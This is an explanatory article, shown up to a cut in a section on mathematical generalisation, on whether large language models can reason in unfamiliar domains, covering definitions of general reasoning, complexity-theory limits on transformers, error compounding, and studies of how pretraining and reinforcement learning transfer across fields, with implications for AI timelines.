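# Whether large language models can reason in domains new to them, and what the answer means for AI timelines

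## What general reasoning means and why forecasters argue about it

General reasoning is careful, step-by-step thinking that carries over to unfamiliar situations. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers and forecasters disagree about how much of this ability they have. Several well-known forecasts extrapolate from these models' recent progress to predict that AI will do the work of human researchers within a few years. If the models cannot reason about things unlike their training material, those forecasts are less well supported, and AI will probably take longer to do that work.

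### How the systems work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It calculates these probabilities using a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more likely. A pretrained model picks up whatever grammar or chemistry it has because it helps predict text, without anyone programming it in.

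A model can answer a question at once, or it can first write intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use a partial result from step three at step ten. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks the final answers, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the right ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model.

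A harness, also called scaffolding, is ordinary software around a model that gives it memory, tools such as a code interpreter, and a way to act. It can change results greatly without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels in a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted the history as it grew. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, then check the program against what had happened so far. Whether a model can do a task therefore often depends on its harness as well as its weights.

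### Two definitions

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), a researcher who posts as eggsyntax defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to do so in novel situations. Careful reasoning and the ability to handle new situations can each occur without the other. A proof checker is careful but can only check proofs, while a clever friend may have ideas on any subject but make frequent mistakes in reasoning.

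Writers in this area do not share a vocabulary. Some call careful reasoning "planning" or "system II thinking", and others say "intelligence" and mostly mean the ability to handle novelty. The wording did not satisfy eggsyntax either. In the comments on a follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax tried a longer definition: the ability to do deduction, induction and abduction (inference to a likely explanation) in any domain, almost without error, and well enough to build a consistent internal model of that domain. A commenter objected that people would not meet this standard, since they make many errors and manage because they can tell, somewhat better than chance, which of their conclusions are sound.

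François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had proposed a different measure five years earlier. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Under this definition, skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. For example, a lookup table could store video game situations with the right move for each, and treat any new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples, it would play the game superbly but be useless for anything else. Similarly, a person who plays chess well has shown intelligence, since nobody is born knowing chess, while a chess program has mainly shown the intelligence of its programmers. A fair measurement therefore has to account for what was built into the system (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience),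 how much the test differs from that practice, and how wide a range of tasks is considered.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. This matters for forecasts because an inefficient learner could still be useful. A system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a graduate student before doing original research would score badly on Chollet's measure, but it would meet eggsyntax's definition, and any laboratory would use it. Efficiency becomes decisive when practice is scarce, as in a new job with its own habits and no manual. There, a system would need continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training, without a new training run by the developer.

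### Three kinds of newness

"Novel" covers several different cases, and a good part of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

- A **new instance** is a familiar task with other particulars: a school word problem about 30 pupils when the practice problems had 24.
- A **new problem in a known field** has no solution the model could have seen, but textbooks already hold the concepts and most of the methods. An open conjecture in graph theory is one.
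- A **new domain** is a subject or environment whose rules the model has not met in training, such as a game without instructions, where finding out the rules is most of the work.

Chollet's 2019 paper has a loosely similar scale. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation handles a whole family of related tasks, including some the designers did not foresee, as a robot would if it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation handles tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet adds that the situation should also be new to the developer, since a developer who knows the test can build the answer into the system. A system crosses any of these gaps through transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another.

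A model can do well at one kind of reasoning and badly at another, so a result on one can be a poor guide to the other. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about graphs, but was scoring under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules. OpenAI noted the contrast with some puzzlement. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up.

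### The argument in three questions

When eggsyntax wrote the original post in June 2024, the leading models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They could hold conversations, write decent code and do plenty of mathematics, but they failed at tasks most people find fairly straightforward, such as rearranging coloured blocks or finding a meeting time that suits several people. One explanation was that their successes were small extensions of examples in the training text, which is so large that nobody has a good sense of what it contains.

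The extreme version of that explanation is the stochastic parrot view, named after a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021. It holds that an LLM uses shallow statistics to string together likely words, without grasping what they are about. The writer Ted Chiang compared LLMs to a blurry JPEG of the web. This view already looked false to eggsyntax in 2024, since models that see only text appear to form internal models of things like game boards. But people who reject the view may overcorrect and assume that LLMs are fully general, and eggsyntax aimed the post at them.

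It asks whether the limit is real or an illusion, whether more scale would remove a real one, and whether tools and scaffolding could get round one that scale leaves in place. The answers bear on timelines, which are forecasts, best given as probability distributions, of when AI will reach a stated level. Short timelines survive most combinations. An illusory limit changes nothing, and a limit that shrinks with scale is one whose cure the scaling forecasts already include. If only tools help, short timelines survive at a price: in 2024 a model had to write out each call to a tool, wait, and read the result, which eggsyntax compared to a computer that keeps swapping its working memory out to disk. Timelines lengthen when the limit is real, another couple of orders of magnitude of scale do not shift it, and tools do not adequately make up for it. In that case dangerous AGI is at least one significant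 breakthrough away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does most cognitive tasks as well as most people.)

These cases are hard to tell apart because a high error rate can look like a missing ability. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers whose argument eggsyntax reports, pointed out that errors compound across the steps of a task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 15-step task with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the probability rises to 86%. A tester would see a model that "cannot plan" become one that usually can, even though the kind of reasoning hasn't changed. The 2024 evidence on tools was mixed. A model with a Python interpreter did surprisingly well on visual puzzles, but the autonomous agents built on LLMs the year before had mostly been disappointing.

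### Straight lines and their vertical axis

The forecast that eggsyntax had in mind, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), came out the same month and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computing power for training grew by about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms contributed about as much again, so "effective compute" rose tenfold a year. Four years at that rate gives a 10,000-fold increase, though Aschenbrenner's own total for the four years after GPT-4 is higher, around 100,000-fold. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a model tools. He argues that growth on that scale took models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright secondary-school pupil (GPT-4), so similar growth should produce a similar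 jump, to a model that can do an AI researcher's job. The date matters so much because AI systems would from then on improve AI, which would then improve AI faster.

Past results gave this argument some support. In 2021, "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a set of competition problems on which GPT-3 scored about 5%. The paper argued that scale alone would be an impractical way to reach strong performance and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The best models reached 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024.

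Chollet disagreed. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel also from June 2024, he described an LLM as a bank of small solution programs. Given a problem, it fetches a program that fits and fills in the new values. Reasoning in the demanding sense means assembling a new program from pieces of old ones when nothing in the bank fits. More scale enlarges the bank, which makes the model more skilful and useful but, in Chollet's view, no more intelligent. When Patel brought up a school mathematics test on which models scored 95%, Chollet called it a memorisation benchmark.

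So the two can accept the same graph and disagree about what its vertical axis measures. If benchmark scores track the ability that research needs, the trend leads to an AI researcher. But if they track the size of the bank, scores can rise forever without reaching that point, because the world keeps producing situations that no bank contains. Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly new to it.

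In a January 2025 remark that Simon Willison reposted, Chollet wrote that a system which passes his original puzzle test has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and more than memorised skill, though passing reveals little about how close it is to a human. This concedes that the difference is one of degree rather than kind, and continued progress along current trends could close such a gap. But Chollet has not adopted Aschenbrenner's view. According to the summary of a March 2026 interview on the Lightcone podcast, he still suggested that general intelligence may require a fundamentally different approach.

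Many other AI experts shared Chollet's doubts about scaling. The forum post *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But a respondent could hold that view and still expect scale to succeed when combined with a new training method or a good harness.

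### One forecaster's changing odds

In June 2024 eggsyntax estimated a 65% chance that the current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, would improve enough to do original AI research, but added in a footnote that they wouldn't bet on either side at those odds. By November eggsyntax had raised the estimate to 80%, mainly because o1-preview had solved about half of a set of disguised block-stacking problems on which earlier models had scored almost nothing. A later overview, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, gives an 85% chance that LLMs will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI. Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a data wall or an unexpected shortage of computing power.

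The rise in these estimates is less smooth than it looks. Making a meaningful contribution is easier than doing original research, and the condition rules out some of the ways to fail, so the wording alone could explain the increase from 80% to 85%. The figures are also undated probabilities that this approach leads to AGI, so a person could hold all of them and still expect AGI to arrive in 2045.

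Eggsyntax's later confidence comes partly from running an experiment in which LLMs succeeded, though unreliably, at scientific research in toy domains invented for the purpose. Eggsyntax is betting that LLMs will become reliable at this, and relies on METR, an evaluation group known for measuring time horizons, to support that view. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes at a given success rate. In December 2025, eggsyntax judged the case for general reasoning to be significantly stronger than in 2024, but still considered the question somewhat open.

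### People off familiar ground

A test of general reasoning should not require perfection, because humans would fail it too. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of noughts and crosses in seven dimensions. Anyone who knows the ordinary game can understand the rules in a minute, but hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training. A board three cells wide in each direction has 3⁷ = 2,187 cells and 37,969 winning lines, compared with nine cells and eight lines in the ordinary game. A simple program could check every line at once. Chollet gives similar examples of human limits. People are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three and helpless in four, and they cannot multiply ten-digit numbers mentally. When asked for the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than one of the crudest rules of thumb. Chollet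 concludes that human intelligence is general only over the range of things that humans deal with.

People also make mistakes on problems that require little memory. In Peter Wason's card task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the upper faces show E, K, 4 and 7. Subjects must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people pick E and 4, or E alone. Most get it right when the same logic appears in a rule about who may drink beer, with ages in place of numbers. Sceptics find the same dependence on familiar material in LLMs. The commenter who raised Wason's task under eggsyntax's November 2024 post cautioned that the subjects in such experiments were often students with little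 reason to try hard, so the results may reflect first reactions more than ability. An LLM that has to answer without a chain of thought is similarly limited, so a fair comparison would give both people and LLMs time and space to write out their reasoning.

The comparison also requires knowing when a problem is unfamiliar. Researchers call an input out of distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the task. This is manageable to judge for an image classifier trained on a fixed set of cat and dog photographs, because the developer knows what the set contains. No agreed measure exists for a model trained on much of the internet, and eggsyntax still knew of none in December 2025. Searching the training text for matching passages can catch a copied problem, but it will miss a problem that has the same solution and a different story. Chollet's objection is about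 problems of this second kind.

Patel challenged Chollet with an example from Google's Gemini 1.5. Google had given the model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, absent from the pretraining data, and the model could then translate into it. But the model had already encountered translation and grammar books in training. A sceptic can say it used another stored program, while a believer can say it learned a language from a book. Neither can show that the other is wrong without a measure of how far the task was from the training data.

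## What a language model can compute in principle

Theorists can settle part of this dispute without knowing anything about the training data. They ask whether there would still be problems a language model could not solve if a developer could set every weight by hand. According to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require, the answer depends mostly on how much the model may write before it responds.

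### One pass through the network

Almost all LLMs are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from each token with information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result for each token. Each layer handles all the tokens at the same time, so a longer text gets more total computation but no more sequential steps.

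This is a handicap when each step of a problem needs the result of the step before. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of swaps, such as the first cup with the third, then the second with the fifth. Each swap is easy to follow, but nobody knows a way to track the ball through a list of any length in a fixed number of rounds, even with a large team working in parallel.

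The problems that such a shallow, parallel machine can solve make up the class TC⁰. Formally, the machine is a circuit whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, and some gates take a majority vote over their inputs. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class includes addition, multiplication and sorting, but probably not the five cups problem, determining whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another, or solving systems of linear equations.

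The exclusions are only probable because they rest on unproved conjectures about complexity classes. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a major result about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. But the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The bound also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model with many layers may well track a dozen swaps in one pass and lose track of the ball later in the list.

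### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate tokens gets another full pass for each one, and each pass can read what the earlier passes wrote. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. At each step, attention fetches the last written position and the next swap, and the small network looks up where that swap sends the ball. Each pass does a small, fixed amount of work, and a list of 500 swaps takes about 500 passes. Writing down the positions therefore lets the model carry out more sequential steps than its layers allow in a single pass.

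Finding the next swap is awkward. The model has to match the number of positions it has written with a place in the list, but attention computes averages, so counts come out as fractions. Seven may appear as 7/40 in one place and 7/52 in another. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash, which turns a count *x* into the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) and rescales it to length one. Dividing all four entries by 40 or by 52 makes no difference after the rescaling, so both sevens become the same vector. Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only when their counts are equal, which lets attention pick out the right place.

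The same device lets a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbols it wrote and which way it moved. To find out what is on the tape at the current spot, the transformer adds up the past moves to locate the spot, then looks for the latest token that wrote there. If a Turing machine finishes a computation in *t* steps, some transformer can therefore do it with *t* intermediate tokens. How much this adds depends on how *t* grows with the length of the input, *n*:

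| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can express |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need logarithmic memory, which probably still excludes the one-way streets |
| About *n* | Every finite-state machine, including the five cups, but nothing that needs more memory than a multiple of *n* |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P: everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

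Chain of thought is thus a resource much like running time, and a problem can require a lot of it. The one-way-street problem takes at most about *n*² tokens, or on the order of a million for a map of 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that fewer would be enough, but they think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice.

Their construction uses the text as its only memory, so the model must be able to read all of it, however long it gets. It also idealises the transformer. Each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects and gives the others exactly zero. No token attends to itself, the normalisation step can act on a chosen part of the internal vector, and numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues later obtained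 a similar gain with fixed precision, showing that chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, while those with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

### A chatbot as a universal computer

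These theorems concern weights that someone could choose, not necessarily those of any real model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, studied an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They translated a small universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine, into 2,027 rules. Each rule maps a pair of symbols to the one or two symbols that should follow. They put all the rules in the model's prompt, showed it two symbols of a string at a time, appended its output to the end of the string, and moved the two-symbol window along by one. With randomness switched off, Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly. This check completes the proof because no other case can arise in a valid run.

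An earlier version by Schuurmans, from 2023, needed an external memory and ordinary code to parse the messages between memory and model. In the 2024 proof, the growing string serves as the memory, and the idealisation is now in how the model reads and writes. A normal chatbot continues from the end of its text, while this one reads two symbols far back in a string of unlimited length and appends its output at the end. The string can grow only because sixteen of the rules append two symbols instead of one. Without that growth, the system would fall short of a full Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided", which is a slight overstatement because some program has to store the string and slide the window. The method is also very slow. By their formula, moving the machine's head one place to the right in a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls to the model.

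The Gemini proof is weak evidence that LLMs can reason, because a much simpler model meets the same standard. The same paper proves that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts the next word from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine under the same reading scheme, and nobody thinks such a table reasons. The paper also conjectures that almost any language model with random weights is already universal, and that training merely makes its behaviour intelligible to people. Moreover, people supplied the program in the Gemini proof. The model applied the 2,027 rules it was given without error, but in a new domain it would have to find the rules itself.

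The theorems refute the sceptical argument that transformers are mathematically incapable of general reasoning, provided the transformers can write out intermediate steps. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* claims no more than this, and adds that a model trained to predict the next token may still not learn to reason. Merrill and Sabharwal give the same warning about their own result. Their upper limits apply to every transformer, however it is trained, but their constructions show only that suitable weights exist.

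### Long multiplication

Language models do not always learn the computations they can express, and in 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably multiply. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on long multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph of small operations to measure how many steps had to be done in sequence and how many results the model had to track in parallel. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was 4% with four digits.

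Lack of practice did not fully explain the failures. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions gave the same pattern, as did training long after the scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version without worked steps. The models had learned fragments of calculations, and the problems they got right tended to contain fragments that also occurred in the training examples. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size missing from the training set, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

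These failures don't come from the TC⁰ bound, since multiplication is inside TC⁰ and the paper notes that transformers can express all three tasks. The models failed to learn the tasks, and different training can produce a different result. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a model on multiplications, only a minority of which (10% or 25% in some runs) included the working. After pretraining, the model's most likely answer was almost never right. But in some runs, answers sampled at random were right about as often as the training examples had included working. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the most likely answer to 100%. Probably, the model had already learned the procedure but seldom used it until reinforcement learning trained it to show its working consistently.

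A learned procedure can also extend far beyond the training examples. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models trained to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits by one- or two-digit numbers kept high accuracy when the longer number had as many as 1,000 digits. *Faith and Fate* found no sign of such extension. The newer result does not directly refute that finding, because it came from state space models, an alternative to the transformer, and they had tools. But it is evidence against the idea that learning from examples can produce only fragments of a procedure.

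When they must answer immediately, current models can multiply larger numbers than earlier models could, but not much larger. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without a chain of thought, but that even frontier models fail at five digits. Very small models still fail on smaller numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) made several of them answer immediately and found that Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit problems right and Gemma 4 E2B only 2.6%. Across all sizes of problem, the Qwen model's wrong answers were off by just 1.1% on average, so it estimated the size of the answer well but got the exact digits wrong. Deployed models rarely have to work this way. They can write out the steps, and Bolton and colleagues note that they often use a tool for larger calculations, though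 they still make mistakes.

### When small errors compound

*Faith and Fate* also makes a theoretical argument for pessimism. A model that gets each step wrong with some fixed probability will almost certainly fail at a task with enough steps. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken used much the same arithmetic to argue for optimism.

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and every step has to be right, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% therefore lifts success on a 15-step task from 46% to 86%. Success falls to one half at log 0.5 / log *p* steps, which is about 13.5 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. For small error rates, this number is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors to a fifth makes the feasible task about five times as long. A time horizon expresses a similar idea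 in hours of human work. Dziri and colleagues calculate how success changes as the task grows at a fixed error rate, while Douglas and Bricken calculate how it changes as the error rate falls on a fixed task. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about whether error rates will keep falling faster than the tasks people care about get longer.

The formula leaves out repair, though *Faith and Fate* does include a term for it. If a model goes wrong with probability *ε* at each step and gets back on track with probability *c*, its success rate over a long task settles near *c*/(*c* + *ε*) instead of falling to zero. *Faith and Fate* takes *c* to be tiny because it considers a model that returns to the right value only by luck. A reasoning model that rereads its work, or an agent that tests its code, has a much larger *c*. With a 5% error rate and a 20% chance per step of finding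 and fixing an existing mistake, the success rate levels off at 80%, however long the task. Real repairs are harder, since fixing a mistake late may mean redoing everything built on it, but the success rate no longer decays exponentially.

Errors are not independent either. Suppose a model averages 95% per step because it gets every step right on 95% of tasks and fails every step of the other 5%. It will then finish a 15-step task 95% of the time, instead of the 46% expected if errors were independent. Patil and colleagues tested seven models, most of them old or small, and found that GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of up to four dependent operations and none of five or more. They attribute this to compounding error, but *pⁿ* cannot drop from 100% to zero in a single step, so something systematic must have gone wrong at the fifth operation.

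Retries can help to distinguish an unreliable model from one that lacks an ability the task requires. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds 46% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts over 95% of the time, and adding a checker that recognises the right answer makes the system dependable. More attempts will not help a model that lacks the ability.

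## What training teaches and how far it carries over

Whether a model lacks an ability or has it but uses it unreliably depends on its training. The two main stages of training are pretraining and reinforcement learning. If either stage teaches general methods, the model could apply them in a field its developers never prepared it for.

### Tracing answers to documents

The dullest explanation of a correct answer is that it was somewhere in the pretraining text. To find out whether a document mattered, a researcher could delete it, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the outcome with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

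influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*

Here *L* is the model's error on the document, and *f* is the log-probability of the answer the model gave. The gradient, ∇, lists how much a quantity changes when each weight rises slightly, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. Giving the document slightly more emphasis in training would shift the weights in the direction −*H*⁻¹∇*L*. Multiplying by ∇*f* gives how much that shift would raise the log-probability of the answer, so a high score means the document made the answer more likely.

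Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining data by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were school mathematics: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

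For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 sums, Ruis and colleagues found passages in the sample with the answer to one of the steps, but these passages did not rank in the top 500.

The passages that ranked high for reasoning often showed a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 passages included code or a formula for calculating a slope. The same was true of the smaller model for 16 of the 20. One of these passages was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which had different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap.

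This is good evidence that the models weren't copying answers, but much weaker evidence against Chollet's position. A model with a bank of solution programs would produce a similar pattern, since it would fetch the slope program and fill in the new numbers. The overlap was also mostly between questions of the same type, as it would be if the model had a separate method for each type. Code was a hint of something broader, since it was unusually influential for all three kinds of reasoning. Passages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also turned up near the top about ten times as often as chance would predict.

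The sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so it could have missed the passages that mattered most. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such elementary mathematics. They also ignored later fine-tuning, and they chose types of reasoning question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so their results describe how the models reason about questions they find easy.

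### One step of reinforcement learning

The second stage starts with a problem whose answer the developer knows. The model writes, say, eight solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the most common method in the studies below, then turns each reward into a score by subtracting the average for the eight and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

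The checker grades only the final answer, so training strengthens whatever is more common in right solutions than in wrong ones, whether or not it helps in other domains. If solutions that double-check a sum succeed more often, double-checking will become more common, and the habit might also help with a contract or a diagnosis. But training will also strengthen the trick of setting up coordinates at the start of a geometry problem if solutions that use it succeed more often, even though it has little use outside geometry.

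Some of what the reward strengthens is hardly reasoning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model with no reinforcement learning scored higher when they were less strict about where in its response it put the answer. They attribute part of the early gain from training to the model learning to present answers in the format the grading requires.

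The useful habits may also predate reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that trace reflective behaviour to the base model, meaning the model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. In one example from the paper, the base model Qwen2.5-7B calculates a negative number of residents while working on a competition problem about a town, writes that this is impossible and starts again.

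### From mathematics to other fields

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the same models before reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive fields, such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else, while the 14-billion-weight version gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere.

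Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a single 1.5-billion-weight model, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. None of the copies improved significantly on the other two areas taken together. Training on mathematics helped with code, but neither helped with the knowledge-intensive fields. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over to fields with similar patterns of reasoning and fade where the patterns differ. That doesn't easily explain why the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got better at mathematics and worse in its own area. The starting model also matters. When they repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.41 points elsewhere.

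Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about reinforcement learning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested over 20 open-weight models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The exceptions had mostly been trained with reinforcement learning, and the rest mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions.

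To isolate the difference, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. The supervised version imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The reinforcement learning version received only the final answers and produced its own solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
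| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two methods did about equally well at mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities. On the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, the average rose from 30% to 45% with supervised fine-tuning and to 51% with reinforcement learning. (The paper prints 60% for the last figure, which doesn't match its own columns.)

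Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less harm because it changes the model less. In answers to one puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, the base model ranked only 15 of the reinforcement-trained model's tokens differently, compared with 390 of the supervised model's. The 2026 abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* narrows the explanation to learning from text the model wrote itself, whether the signal comes from a reward or from supervised training.

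The training material also affects how far learning carries over. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked examples of deduction, induction and abduction in abstract symbols. They report gains of up to 14.6 on realistic tasks in ordinary language. That is the best result among several methods and tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training improves only the field it covers.

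Breaking Barriers conflicts with these results less than its title suggests. The 1.5-billion-weight model in its controlled experiment had already learned to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. If checking and backtracking are general habits, the model probably had them before the experiment, leaving further training to add mostly tricks specific to the training domain. Huan and colleagues started from a base model with nearly everything to learn, including how to answer a question in the expected form, which may explain much of the rise in its planning and conversation scores. The two studies' results are consistent on medicine, where reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the HeadQA score by only 2.6 points, perhaps because medical exams test recall, which better reasoning can't supply.

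### Harder, combined and reframed problems

Transfer can also fail within mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated problems from 40 templates to control exactly what a model practised. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three kinds of generalisation.

Exploratory generalisation means solving a harder version of the same problem, such as counting the rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on octagons. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on logic grid puzzles, where the model began at 30%, by 61 points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. But when the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers at difficulty levels 1 to 4, its accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%.

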